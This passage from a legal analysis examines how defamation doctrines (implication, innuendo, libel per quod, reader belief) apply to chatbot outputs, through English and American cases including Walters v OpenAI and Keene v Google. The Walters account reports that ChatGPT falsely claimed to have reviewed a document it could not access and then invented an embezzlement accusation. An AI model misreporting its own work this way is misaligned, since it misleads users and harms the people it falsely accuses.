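The English defence of truth applies to the imputation, not to the separate facts, because defamation law protects reputation. A false belief about T does the same harm to T's reputation whether readers got it from a false sentence or from the two true facts in output B. American courts have often reached the same result, and the Tennessee Supreme Court explained why especially clearly.

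In June 1971 the *Memphis Press-Scimitar* reported that a woman had arrived at the home of a Mrs Nichols, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot at him and then at her. Readers took this to mean that the wife had caught the two in an affair. In fact the two had been sitting in the living room talking with Mrs Nichols's husband and two neighbours. The newspaper argued that every material fact it had printed was true. The wife had found her husband at the house with Mrs Nichols, as reported, although the shooting happened in the afternoon and not at night.

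Justice Brock, in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), held that the truth of the individual statements was no defence. Truth protects a publisher only if the defamatory meaning is true. To decide this, a court compares the effect of the published words on the reader's mind with the effect the full facts would have had. Nobody who knew about the husband and the neighbours would have concluded that there was an affair, so leaving them out made the entire article false. Mrs Nichols testified that people telephoned to say "Oh, you finally got caught", and a colleague of her husband's testified that people called her a whore. English rules would have excluded such evidence on the question of what the article meant.

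Chatbots that search the web can make a very similar omission. The reporter looked for stories in police reports, and there were two on the shooting. The arrest report mentioned only the three people involved, while the offence report also mentioned Mr Nichols and the neighbours. The parties disputed whether both reports had been available when he wrote. A model whose search retrieved only the arrest report would produce much the same summary.

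Brock's test and the English method can lead to different results. Under Brock's test, T has a strong argument against the output that mentions his charge and omits his acquittal, because the full facts would have left a very different impression. In England, if the judge decided that the sentence meant only that there had been reasonable grounds to suspect T in 2021, the developer might be able to prove that true, since a jury can acquit a person whom the police reasonably suspected. T would do better to argue that the sentence, with no mention of a verdict, means that there are still grounds to suspect him.

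Publishers have a serious objection to liability for true facts. Almost any two facts about a person will suggest something to some reader, so a newspaper that has checked every sentence may still fail to foresee what readers will infer from them together. If it must pay damages when it guesses wrong, it may leave out true facts that the public ought to have. English courts address this mainly by rejecting meanings that only a suspicious reader would draw. American courts, which must also consider the First Amendment, are divided over whether that limit is enough.

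### American tests for an implied meaning

The usual American starting point is section 563 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, a communication means what its recipient correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably, understands it to express. The judge first decides whether the words could reasonably have the meaning the claimant alleges, and the jury then decides whether the recipient understood them that way. Most states have no equivalent of the single meaning rule. If a sentence can reasonably be read as either innocent or defamatory, the jury usually chooses between those meanings.

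*Milkovich* shows how an opinion can imply a fact. Michael Milkovich, a coach, testified at a hearing about a brawl at a high-school wrestling match. A columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied. The newspaper defended this as opinion, but the Supreme Court held that a reasonable reader could take it as an assertion that he had committed perjury, which a court could test against the evidence. Chief Justice Rehnquist explained that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that support the conclusion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers "In my assessment, parents should keep their children away from T" implies that there are facts about T that justify the warning.

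Courts disagree more sharply about implications drawn from true facts. *Turner v. KTRK Television* (2000) concerned a Houston station's report on Sylvester Turner, a mayoral candidate, and his connection with a client who had faked his own death for the insurance money. The Texas Supreme Court held that a broadcaster can defame someone by omitting facts or juxtaposing them misleadingly, even if it states each fact accurately. Turner still lost because he had not proved actual malice. The Iowa Supreme Court also accepted defamation by implication in *Stevens v. Iowa Newspapers* (2007), a case about a column stating that a departing sportswriter rarely attended the events he wrote about. Even if that was literally accurate, it could give readers a false idea of how he worked.

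Other courts require more. *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993) concerned a *Philadelphia Inquirer* article that questioned the finances of a charity sending gift packages to soldiers. The federal appeals court whose region includes Maryland and Virginia held that a claimant must make an especially rigorous showing when the stated facts are true. A reasonable reader must be able to draw the false inference, and the language must also affirmatively suggest that the author intends or endorses it. A New York appeals court adopted a similar test in *Stepanov v. Dow Jones* (2014), which concerned a *Barron's* article about Russian tax fraud.

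Texas has since moved some way towards that position. In *Dallas Morning News v. Tatum* (2018), parents sued over a column that criticised families who conceal suicides. The column used as an example the obituary they had written, which attributed their teenager's death to a car crash. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that the column could imply that the parents had been deceptive. But it required a claimant to find evidence within the publication that the publisher intended or endorsed the implication, and it treated this implication as a protected opinion.

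The stricter test protects a reporter who sets out awkward facts and leaves readers to judge. However, writers skilled at insinuation can escape liability under it because they never endorse anything. It is also unclear whether a test of the author's endorsement makes sense for a language model, but the test's other half, what the words reasonably convey, applies to a model's text as it does to a columnist's.

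Illinois has gone furthest in protecting the speaker, though only for some claims. Under its innocent construction rule, which the state's supreme court gave its modern form in *Chapski v. Copley Press* (1982), the judge reads the words in context and gives them their natural and obvious meaning. If the words can reasonably have an innocent meaning, or can reasonably refer to someone other than the claimant, they are not libellous per se, however plausible the defamatory reading is. The judge should not strain to find an innocent meaning. A claimant whose per se claim fails can still sue for libel per quod but must then prove financial loss. English judges, by contrast, consider a reader who always prefers the less derogatory meaning to be naive.

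The result for Output B would therefore vary by state. Suppose T had given notice months earlier to take a job elsewhere. In a court that followed *Memphis Publishing* or *Turner*, he could probably reach a jury, because the output omitted a fact that would have kept readers from connecting his departure to the police. Under *Chapin* or *Stepanov* he would probably fail, because those courts require more than the implication itself. "In the week that" is a neutral way to date an event, and the sentence has no "amid" or "suddenly" to suggest endorsement. T could reply that the police investigation has no other reason to be in the sentence, but that is still an argument about what the juxtaposition implies. In Illinois the judge could read the sentence as simple chronology, which would leave T with a claim per quod.

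### Keene v. Google

An Illinois case has come closest of any American dispute to testing these rules on generated text. According to the opinion excerpted in Volokh's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (Reason, 2026), James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence for the FBI in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

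Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews made at least four false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025: that he was serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions; that he was serving such a sentence for the murders of three women; that he "was convicted of drug trafficking"; and that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The first three answered a search for his net worth, and the fourth answered a search for whether he was still alive. Hall has served his life sentence in Butner, so the software apparently confused Keene with Hall, the man he informed on, much as Bing confused the two Battles. Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement.

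On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, allowed the claim to proceed over the first, second and fourth statements. The third did not go forward, presumably because Keene had pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs and could not easily show that it was false. Durkin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the facts Keene alleged were true. He decided that an ordinary reader could have taken the surviving statements as assertions of fact, but did not decide whether Google had libelled Keene.

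Google had argued that users could easily check the Overviews against the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin replied that Google's precedents did not support the idea that a link to correct information removes a defamatory meaning. Only a user who opened the page would discover the contradiction, and many had no reason to. In *Charleston*, by contrast, the actors lost because the explanation was in the article itself. Durkin thought the citation hurt Google's case, because a factual statement with a source attached looks like a summary of the source. He also declined to consider Google's warning that Overviews may include mistakes, because the parties disputed whether it had appeared.

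Those three statements were outright falsehoods, and "life sentence without parole" has no obvious innocent reading. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, contains harder examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), it alleges that Google, when asked about his net worth, replied that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". Newer Overviews, from July and September 2026, allegedly described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and one said his old sentence was for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says that he never sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin.

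The weapons claims are ordinary disputes about truth, and Google may argue that adding guns does little further harm to a drug dealer's reputation. "Refers to a criminal" names no crime, and its meaning depends on what the reader supplies. Google could say that the phrase is substantially true of a man who pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. It could also argue, under the second part of the Illinois rule, that "the name refers to a criminal, not a celebrity" reads naturally as a statement about some other James Keene. Keene could answer that a search for his own net worth was plainly about him, and that a reader who learned of the pardon, the expunged conviction and his work for the FBI would come away with a very different idea of him. Brock made the same comparison for Mrs Nichols. But under the innocent construction rule, a reasonable alternative reading would defeat a claim of libel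 per se, the only claim in Keene's amended complaint.

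## Meanings that depend on what the reader already knows

Only readers who know that the house was a hostel for released sex offenders would take Output C, "T used to live at 14 Mill Lane", as an accusation against T, so in England he would have to rely on a true innuendo. English judges developed most of the rules for such claims in cases about newspapers, several of which did not know what their words implied.

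### Harmless words and ignorant publishers

In June 1928 the chocolate makers J. S. Fry & Sons advertised in two national newspapers with a caricature of Cyril Tolley, a leading amateur golfer, without asking his permission. A packet of Fry's chocolate stuck out of his pocket, and a limerick had his caddie compare his drive to the chocolate. Tolley complained that readers would suppose he had agreed to the advertisement, probably for money, and had betrayed his status as an amateur. He did not claim that the drawing itself was defamatory.

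The House of Lords decided the case in 1931, and Defamation - Case Law's *Tolley v J S Fry* (2007) reprints the speeches. Viscount Dunedin reasoned that any reader could judge from the picture and its surroundings whether the advertisement suggested that Tolley had consented, but that whether consent would disgrace him depended on what golfers knew. A fellow amateur testified that many people would doubt Tolley's status, and the secretary of two golf clubs said that any reputable club would ask such a man to resign. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases* classes the case as a true innuendo because readers had to know that Tolley was an amateur. Four of the five Lords upheld the jury's verdict for him, although a new jury had to reconsider the £1,000 in damages.

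Lord Blanesburgh, dissenting, thought the advertisement so vulgar that nobody who knew anything about Tolley could have believed he had agreed to it, and the ruinous consequences for an amateur made consent even less likely. A developer could make a similar argument about output C, since the neighbours who know about the hostel may also know T well enough to disbelieve the accusation.

Fry's knew that Tolley was an amateur, but the *Daily Mirror* apparently knew nothing about Mildred Cassidy when it published a photograph of her husband with another woman. The caption announced the couple's engagement and called him "Mr Corrigan", a name he used at the races. According to Quimbee's *Cassidy v. Daily Mirror Newspapers, Ltd*, he had told the photographer that he was engaged. The caption did not mention Mrs Cassidy, but she argued that people who knew her as his wife would conclude that she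 had been living with him unmarried.

Mrs Cassidy won £500 in *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929), and the Court of Appeal upheld the award by a majority, as Papers Past's *Peculiar Libel Appeal* reported at the time. Lord Justice Russell said that liability depends on the fact of defamation, not on what the defamer intended. Lord Justice Scrutton added that a publisher is liable for the reasonable inferences from his words "whether he foresaw them or not".

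Readers' knowledge can also identify the person accused. According to vLex's *Morgan v Odhams Press Ltd*, *The Sun* reported in November 1965 that a dog-doping gang had kidnapped a young woman and kept her in a house in Finchley. The article named no kidnapper. Johnny Morgan had gone about with the woman at the time, and she had stayed at his flat in Cricklewood. He sued, arguing that people who knew this would take him for one of the gang. A jury awarded him £4,750, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it thought the article needed some "key or pointer" to him.

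Lord Reid (1971) called it artificial to require that the words themselves point to the claimant. If someone falsely writes that X is illegitimate, X's mother can sue, although no word in the statement refers to her. It also did not matter whether the publisher had heard of the claimant or could have discovered the facts that led readers to him. The House of Lords restored the finding of liability and ordered a new trial on damages. According to a summary of *Morgan v Odhams Press Ltd*, Lord Reid acknowledged that some people may think the law has gone too far. He pointed to two safeguards. The claimant must give details of the special facts, and a judge can stop a claim if no sensible person who knew them would make the connection.

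On this reasoning, a chatbot could defame T without naming him. The sentence "Police are investigating a teacher who left the school in June" would defame him if he was the only teacher who left that month and the user knew that.

### Naming the readers who knew

In 1973 a newspaper on Teesside published an article about Mr Fullam, a newly appointed deputy headmaster. He complained that it meant he had fathered an illegitimate child, but only readers who knew when he had married and when the child was born could have understood it that way. In *Fullam v Newcastle Chronicle* (1977) the Court of Appeal required him to identify readers who knew those dates. Lord Justice Scarman allowed an exception for facts so well known in the newspaper's area that some readers must have been aware of them.

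If a statement is defamatory only to readers who know certain other facts, they must know those facts when they read it. *Grappelli v Derek Block (Holdings) Ltd* (1981) concerned agents who had booked concerts for the jazz violinist Stéphane Grappelli without his authority. When they had to cancel, they told the concert halls, falsely, that he was seriously ill and might never tour again. Saying that a man is ill is not defamatory. But newspapers then advertised other Grappelli concerts for the same dates, and he argued that anyone who saw the advertisements would think he had given a false excuse. The Court of Appeal held that a defamation claim arises when the words are published, so facts that readers learn later cannot make an innocent statement defamatory.

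In September 2009 *The Sunday Times* reported that Elena Baturina, the wife of the mayor of Moscow, had bought a mansion in Highgate for £50 million through an offshore company. She denied it. The story was harmless on its face, but a Russian presidential decree of that May required officials to declare their families' property, and her published declaration did not include the mansion. Readers who knew this would infer that she had broken the law.

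In *Baturina v Times Newspapers Ltd*, Eady (2010) refused to assume that any reader in England knew all that was needed to see the implied meaning: the decree, the contents of Baturina's declaration, and a Russian lawyer's view that the decree bound wives in practice as well as husbands. He let her sue only over copies sold in Russia. According to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the Court of Appeal restored the rest of her claim in 2011 because it saw no difference in principle between the two countries. But it applied the rule in *Fullam*, not the exception, so she had to identify specific readers in each country.

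The appeal also raised the question of whether a publisher should be liable for an innuendo that it neither knew of nor could reasonably have foreseen, now that the Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of expression. The best precedent for the newspaper was *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), in which a woman sued over a newspaper advertisement for a pornographic website. According to the judgment, the photograph showed a glamour model who had agreed to its publication and was allegedly the "spit and image" of the claimant. The judge held that liability for unknown lookalikes would restrict free expression too much. The Court of Appeal left *Cassidy* as good law and declined to extend the judge's decision to a newspaper that had published an untrue story and could not use the defence for responsible journalism in the public interest.

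That reasoning works against the developer on output C, because T never lived in Mill Lane and the sentence is false. If T had lived there ten years before the house became a hostel, however, the sentence would be true and only its implication false. The developer could then argue that *O'Shea* is the closer precedent, since the advertisement also showed something true that a few readers misunderstood. T could reply that *O'Shea* concerned a photograph of somebody else, whereas the sentence is about him.

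The Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 53B requires T to plead the innuendo separately from any natural and ordinary meaning and to identify the extraneous facts behind it. The single meaning rule allows this because the innuendo is a second meaning for readers who know those facts. T must also state when, how and to whom the developer published the words. If he does not know who received them, he can plead facts that show publication and its extent. The duty to list the readers who knew the extraneous facts comes from *Fullam*, as the direction does not expressly impose it. T's pleading might therefore state that his neighbour at number 16 received output C on 3 March and knew that number 14 had been a hostel for released sex offenders.

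The Court of Appeal in *Baturina* wanted the names of readers who had "appreciated the innuendo". 5RB comments that the older cases required only readers who knew the facts, and that one of the judges, Lord Justice Sedley, doubted whether witnesses could describe their reactions at all. T's neighbour could certainly testify about the hostel, but it is less clear whether she could also say that she took T for a sex offender.

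True innuendo also costs more to litigate. The Court of Appeal noted in *Hemming* that judges usually decide ordinary meaning early, often from the text alone, but are wary of deciding meaning early when it depends on disputed evidence about what readers knew.

### The tweet about Lord McAlpine

The closest English case to a chatbot implying a false accusation of a sexual crime concerned a seven-word tweet. On Friday 2 November 2012 the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast an interview with Steven Messham, who was abused as a boy in a care home in Wales. He said that one of his abusers was a leading Conservative politician from the Thatcher years, but he had identified the wrong man. The programme said it did not have enough evidence to name the politician. Newspapers repeated the story over the weekend, and Twitter users guessed at the name.

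On the Sunday, Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, asked her 56,000 Twitter followers, "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?" She added "Innocent face" between asterisks, as a stage direction. "Trending" meant that his name was on Twitter's list of suddenly popular topics. McAlpine, a former treasurer of the Conservative Party, was innocent. He had retired from the party's central office in 1990 and lived quietly in southern Italy.

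McAlpine sued Bercow for libel, and the court tried the meaning of the tweet first. No witnesses gave evidence, mainly because English courts do not let readers testify about how they understood a text. Bercow admitted most of the background. Her barrister argued that she had asked a plain question with a deadpan expression. The barrister added that the reports had not named McAlpine and gave few details, that many people had never heard of him, and that only a reader eager for scandal would see an accusation. McAlpine's barrister replied that people sometimes ask a question they know the answer to because they want to bring the answer into the open.

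In *McAlpine v. Bercow*, Tugendhat (2013) took the reasonable reader to be a typical follower of Bercow, who probably shared her interest in politics. By the Sunday of her tweet, such a reader would have known that Messham had accused an unnamed Conservative politician and that the BBC had withheld the name. The judge could see no sensible reason to add "Innocent face" to a sincere question, so he read the words as irony. Followers did not need to remember McAlpine, because his title showed that he was a peer, and many peers have had careers in politics. With no other explanation for his sudden prominence, a reasonable reader would infer that he was the accused politician and that Bercow had supplied "the last piece in the jigsaw".

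The tweet's natural and ordinary meaning was therefore that McAlpine was a paedophile who had sexually abused boys in care. Tugendhat rejected any milder meaning because the news reports had repeated an accusation of guilt, not described a police inquiry. Under the repetition rule, Bercow was treated as if she had made the accusation herself, with the missing name added.

Tugendhat also gave a second route to the same meaning in case he was wrong about the first. If the background was not general knowledge, the tweet carried a true innuendo, but only to the few readers who remembered or had learnt that McAlpine had been a prominent Conservative in the Thatcher years. McAlpine had not named any such readers, but Tugendhat inferred from the size and interests of Bercow's following that there were some, much as Scarman's exception in *Fullam* permits. The first route would have let McAlpine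 claim for harm to his reputation among her followers generally, and the second only for harm among those few. Bercow agreed to pay damages, as *Sally Bercow agrees to pay damages to Lord McAlpine* (Hollander, 2013) reported on the day of the ruling.

A chatbot could complete an accusation made elsewhere by supplying a name, even if its answer contains no irony. Suppose a local newspaper reports that an unnamed chemistry teacher at T's school, in fact a colleague of T's, has been arrested on suspicion of abuse. A user asks the chatbot, "Who is the teacher they arrested?" Its search finds a staff page for only one chemistry teacher, T, and it answers, "T teaches chemistry at the school." The statement is true, but as an answer to that question it identifies T as the suspect. The accusation would probably be at Chase Level 2, reasonable grounds to suspect, because the newspaper reported an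 arrest and not a victim's account. If the user had asked only for a list of the school's chemistry teachers, T would have to rely on the user's knowledge of the newspaper report to show that the answer was defamatory.

### Libel per quod

In many American states output C would be a libel per quod, and T would have to prove special damages, a measurable financial loss. California's Civil Code requires this proof unless the libel is defamatory "without the necessity of explanatory matter." It limits special damages to losses in property, business, trade, profession or occupation, including money spent because of the libel.

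Illinois uses "per quod" more broadly. Under *Bryson v. News America Publications* (1996), a claim is per quod if the words need extrinsic facts to be defamatory, or if they are openly defamatory but fall outside a short list of accusations, such as serious crime, that the state treats as obviously harmful. The accusation in Output A is on that list. Output C conveys an equally serious accusation, but a claim over it is per quod because the reader must already know about the hostel.

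Some states have rejected the special damages requirement. In *Hinsdale v. Orange County Publications* (1966), a New York newspaper had announced the engagement of a man and a woman who were each married to someone else. New York's highest court let them sue without proof of special damages because people in the area could be expected to know about the marriages. Mrs Cassidy's claim was much the same. In the *Memphis Publishing* case about Mrs Nichols, the Tennessee Supreme Court abandoned the distinction between per se and per quod and required every claimant to prove actual harm. The *Restatement* also treats any libel as actionable without special damages, even if its meaning is not apparent on its face.

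The requirement comes largely from slander, where plaintiffs generally had to prove a financial loss unless the accusation was one of a few grave kinds, called slander per se. Courts borrowed that label for libel, and some borrowed the requirement with it. Its defenders say it protects a publisher who had no warning that the words were harmful, such as an editor who prints an engagement notice. A developer could make the same argument about output C, since a filter that looks for accusations would not stop an address.

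The argument against the requirement is that it has little to do with how badly a libel hurts someone. The people who know the extrinsic facts are often those whose opinion matters most to the claimant, and they can shun him without costing him any money. T has no special damages if his neighbour only stops speaking to him, but he does if she cancels $2,000 of tutoring because of output C. Because a chatbot answers one user at a time, that loss may be easier to trace. T would still have to prove fault, which is harder when the words look harmless.

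### What is on the screen and what only the user knows

To decide whether T needs a true innuendo, a court would have to separate the context of the output from the user's private knowledge. Nicklin (2020) drew that line for social media in the English case *Riley v Murray*, which concerned a tweet about the television presenter Rachel Riley. The defendant wanted the judge to read it in light of other tweets from the same evening. Nicklin refused because it was almost random which of them any follower had seen. For the ordinary meaning, a judge can consider facts that practically everybody knows, material that forms part of the publication, such as a linked page, and directly available context, such as earlier posts in the same discussion. Anything only some readers would have known can support only a true innuendo.

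A user's prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation are on the same screen as the answer, so they should count as directly available context. The Court of Appeal took at least as broad a view of context in *Hemming*. The claimant, a former MP, had pleaded a list of outside facts to explain how readers would recognise him in a journalist's post. The judges did not need those facts, because other entries on the same web page named him and described his lawsuit against her. They held that the post referred to him and meant, among other things, that there were reasonable grounds to investigate whether he wanted to cover up crimes of his own.

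Output C therefore has a different legal character for different users:

| User | What the user knows on reading output C | Likely result in England |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger in another city | Only the address | No defamatory meaning |
| A neighbour | That the house was a hostel for released sex offenders | True innuendo; T must plead the hostel and name the neighbour |
| Someone whose prompt reads "Which released sex offenders lived at the Mill Lane hostel?" | The hostel is in the prompt | Ordinary innuendo |
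| Someone who hears about the hostel a week later | Only the address, at the time | No libel, under *Grappelli* |

The question is still what a reasonable person with the neighbour's knowledge would think. Most people who hear that a man used to live in a sex offenders' hostel will not think he was the warden, so it seems a weak answer for the developer to say that wardens sometimes live in hostels too.

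The last user might ask the chatbot, "What was 14 Mill Lane?" If it correctly replies that the house was a hostel for released sex offenders, the two answers together accuse T. *Grappelli* would not protect the developer, because the second answer is a new publication and the user reads it with the first still on the screen. If the user instead hears about the hostel elsewhere and then reopens the old conversation, T could argue that sending the text to the user's screen again is a fresh publication, as English courts have held for articles in online archives.

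A developer could object to using the prompt in this way because the user, not the developer, writes it. In *Monroe v Hopkins* (2017), a libel case between a food writer and a newspaper columnist, Mr Justice Warby said that context for which a defendant is not responsible cannot count against the defendant in deciding what the words mean. But he was discussing how a tweet can appear in different surroundings to different people, whereas a chatbot generates its output from the prompt, as a reply to it. Someone who answers "yes" to the question "Did T abuse those children?" can hardly disclaim the question. The objection is stronger if the user invented the background, for example by asserting that an ordinary house was a hostel.

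The developer's or deployer's standing instructions and the passages that a search retrieves go into the model's input and shape its answer, but the user may see neither. Since meaning depends on the reader, text the user does not see should not affect what the answer means, even if a retrieved passage described the hostel. If the answer links to that passage, a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable user would have opened it. Nicklin calls this sort of question a fine matter of judgment.

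His distinction between what all readers know and what only some know is hard to apply to a chatbot, because an output may have just one reader. If that reader is the neighbour, every reader of output C knows about the hostel. T might argue that the hostel is therefore part of the context and that he need not plead a true innuendo. This argument would probably fail, because what the neighbour knows about the hostel is special knowledge, not general knowledge. The developer can also fairly expect to know in advance which outside facts T relies on.

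### Stored memory and chat logs

Some chatbots keep notes from past conversations and add them to the model's input in later ones. Suppose that in March the neighbour complains to the chatbot about the hostel next door, and in June she asks about T. The output reads, "He used to live next door to you, at number 14."

The March conversation does not appear on the screen in June. *Libel and Facebook videos*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, discusses the similar case of a newspaper series. A party who says that earlier articles change the meaning of a later one is generally relying on extrinsic facts, because not every reader will have seen the earlier ones. An English court might well treat the March conversation the same way, although here the same person took part in both conversations.

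Stored memory may make true innuendoes more common. A newspaper explains its references because its readers know different things, but someone writing to one known reader leaves out what that reader already knows, as A did in the Arizona court's example when writing to B about the murdered man's visitor. A model with the neighbour's notes in its input may likewise leave out the hostel, so its sentence could look innocent to everyone but her.

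*The Sun* could not have known who had seen Johnny Morgan with the young woman, but in the neighbour's case the developer's computers hold a note that this reader knows about the hostel. Probably no employee has read the note, and a court deciding on fault may not treat it as the company's knowledge. But because of the note, the developer could no longer argue that nothing it held connected number 14 with sex offenders.

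Proof depends heavily on who holds the records. Anyone can buy a copy of a newspaper, whereas output C exists only in the user's account and the company's logs. T will usually learn of it from someone else, who may be his best witness. The neighbour can produce a dated screenshot and testify that she knew about the hostel, which would satisfy *Fullam* for one reader.

To find others, T would need the logs. They could show which accounts received an output placing him in Mill Lane, and when. Sometimes they would show what a user knew, if she had typed "I grew up on Mill Lane" or mentioned the hostel. They cannot show what a user knew but never typed, so T would still have to find those users and persuade them to testify.

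T also has to name the readers in his particulars of claim, before the developer normally has to disclose its documents. An English court can order disclosure before a claim starts, but the judge would have to weigh the privacy of users who had asked about T in confidence, and the developer may already have deleted some conversations.

Without the logs, T could try Scarman's exception and ask the court to infer that some recipients knew about the hostel. That worked for McAlpine because all of Bercow's followers could see the same tweet. But a chatbot may give one Mill Lane resident the false address and another a different answer to the same question, because it picks each word from several likely ones. T would have a better chance if a search engine had shown many people in the town a summary containing the false address.

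## Whether users take the output as fact

A developer can accept that output B insinuates something about T but argue that nobody would believe it. Chatbots come with warnings that they make mistakes, so, the argument goes, a user who has seen the warnings does not read an answer as a statement of fact. A Georgia judge accepted this argument in May 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the case about the invented embezzlement claim against a radio host. The reader in that case, Fred Riehl, was unusually well placed to doubt what he read.

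### What Riehl asked and what he knew

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigations of it. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had its press release, which linked to the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary.

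Riehl then opened a new conversation, entered only the complaint's web address and asked ChatGPT to list the accusations. It replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. He entered the address again. This time ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked "can you read this" and gave the address a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named Mark Walters, who had never been the foundation's treasurer, as the defendant.

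Riehl had received several warnings. OpenAI's terms of use, which he had accepted in January and again that day when he bought a subscription, warned that the output might not reflect real people, places or facts and advised users to check it. A line below the text box also warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked for news reports of the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. Because this reply came after the accusation, it cannot have affected his first reading.

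Riehl searched for the accusation online and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, told him the accusation was false. These checks took about an hour and a half, and Riehl did not publish the accusation.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed in the meantime. OpenAI stressed his testimony that he knew at once that the summary was wrong, because he had seen the real complaint and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted other answers from the same deposition. Riehl had called the statements "very convincing" and had testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He had also disbelieved the message about internet access, because ChatGPT then claimed that it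 had read the document. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had testified that he suspected, at one point, that ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit against Walters. It did not accept that he had really suspected this, and argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way.

### Three grounds for one judgment

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, finding nothing for a jury to decide. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three grounds for the ruling.

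Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, words are defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand them as describing "actual facts" about the claimant. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, given the warnings, the messages about internet access and the knowledge cutoff, and his earlier experience of "flat-out fictional responses". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025) reprints her statement that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it".

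A user who checks a chatbot's output seems to think it may be true, since people have no reason to verify an obvious joke. The test of whether a statement could reasonably be understood as describing "actual facts" owes much to cases about fantasy and satire, such as *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), in which a magazine story gave a beauty queen impossible powers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Riehl had asked for a summary of a legal document and received something that looked like one. His testimony that he suspected Walters also looks like disputed evidence, which judges normally leave to a jury.

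Cason's second ground was fault. Even as a private person, Walters would have had to show negligence, and he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented things. Cason replied that this amounted to strict liability, since no amount of care would then allow a company to run a language model without being liable for every mistake. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

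Cason also classed Walters as a public figure on the subject of gun rights, so he needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. He argued that the warnings provided it, because a company that constantly tells users its statements are unreliable must know it is circulating falsehoods. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and there was none. The warnings helped OpenAI on negligence. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes her finding that "robust and recurrent warnings" were part of the company's reasonable care.

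The third ground was damages. Walters had testified that the output did him no harm. He argued that the law presumes harm from an accusation as serious as embezzlement, but Cason held that Walters's own testimony rebutted the presumption. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had not shown actual malice and had never asked for a retraction, as Georgia requires. He had argued that asking would be pointless because OpenAI could hardly use a later session to retract what ChatGPT had written in an earlier one.

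### One reader and other readers

Cason wrote that the first ground alone was enough to decide the case. That ground would also matter most to other claimants, since nearly every chatbot carries a warning. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog says that if such disclaimers are enough to negate liability, "this litigation genre is moot".

But her question was about a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, and few users are in it. Riehl could compare the summary with the real complaint, and he knew the man it accused. A parent who asks a chatbot about T, a possible tutor, has neither advantage. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, so a parent using one would not see a message that the software cannot read documents, which was one of the clearest warnings Riehl received. A citation instead suggests that the output is factual, as Judge Durkin thought in *Keene v. Google*.

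Cason's ruling is also from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges, and she would have reached the same result without the first ground. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), postponed the question of Google's warnings until after discovery, when the parties have exchanged evidence, and noted that Delaware does not require proof that any recipient believed the statement. An article on the English media-law blog Inforrm, written a year after *Walters*, suggests that Cason's view of the reasonable user will become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work.

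### Warnings and rumours

To argue that its warnings mattered legally, OpenAI relied on decisions in which cautious language kept a statement from having a defamatory meaning. In one, the writer had used phrases such as "could" and "we do not know". Walters answered that the speakers in those cases had offered opinions or predictions, whereas ChatGPT presented its statements about him as facts and attached the same general disclaimer to everything. He also cited *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), a Georgia appeal about a novel, which held that labeling a work "fiction" does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage to describe real events.

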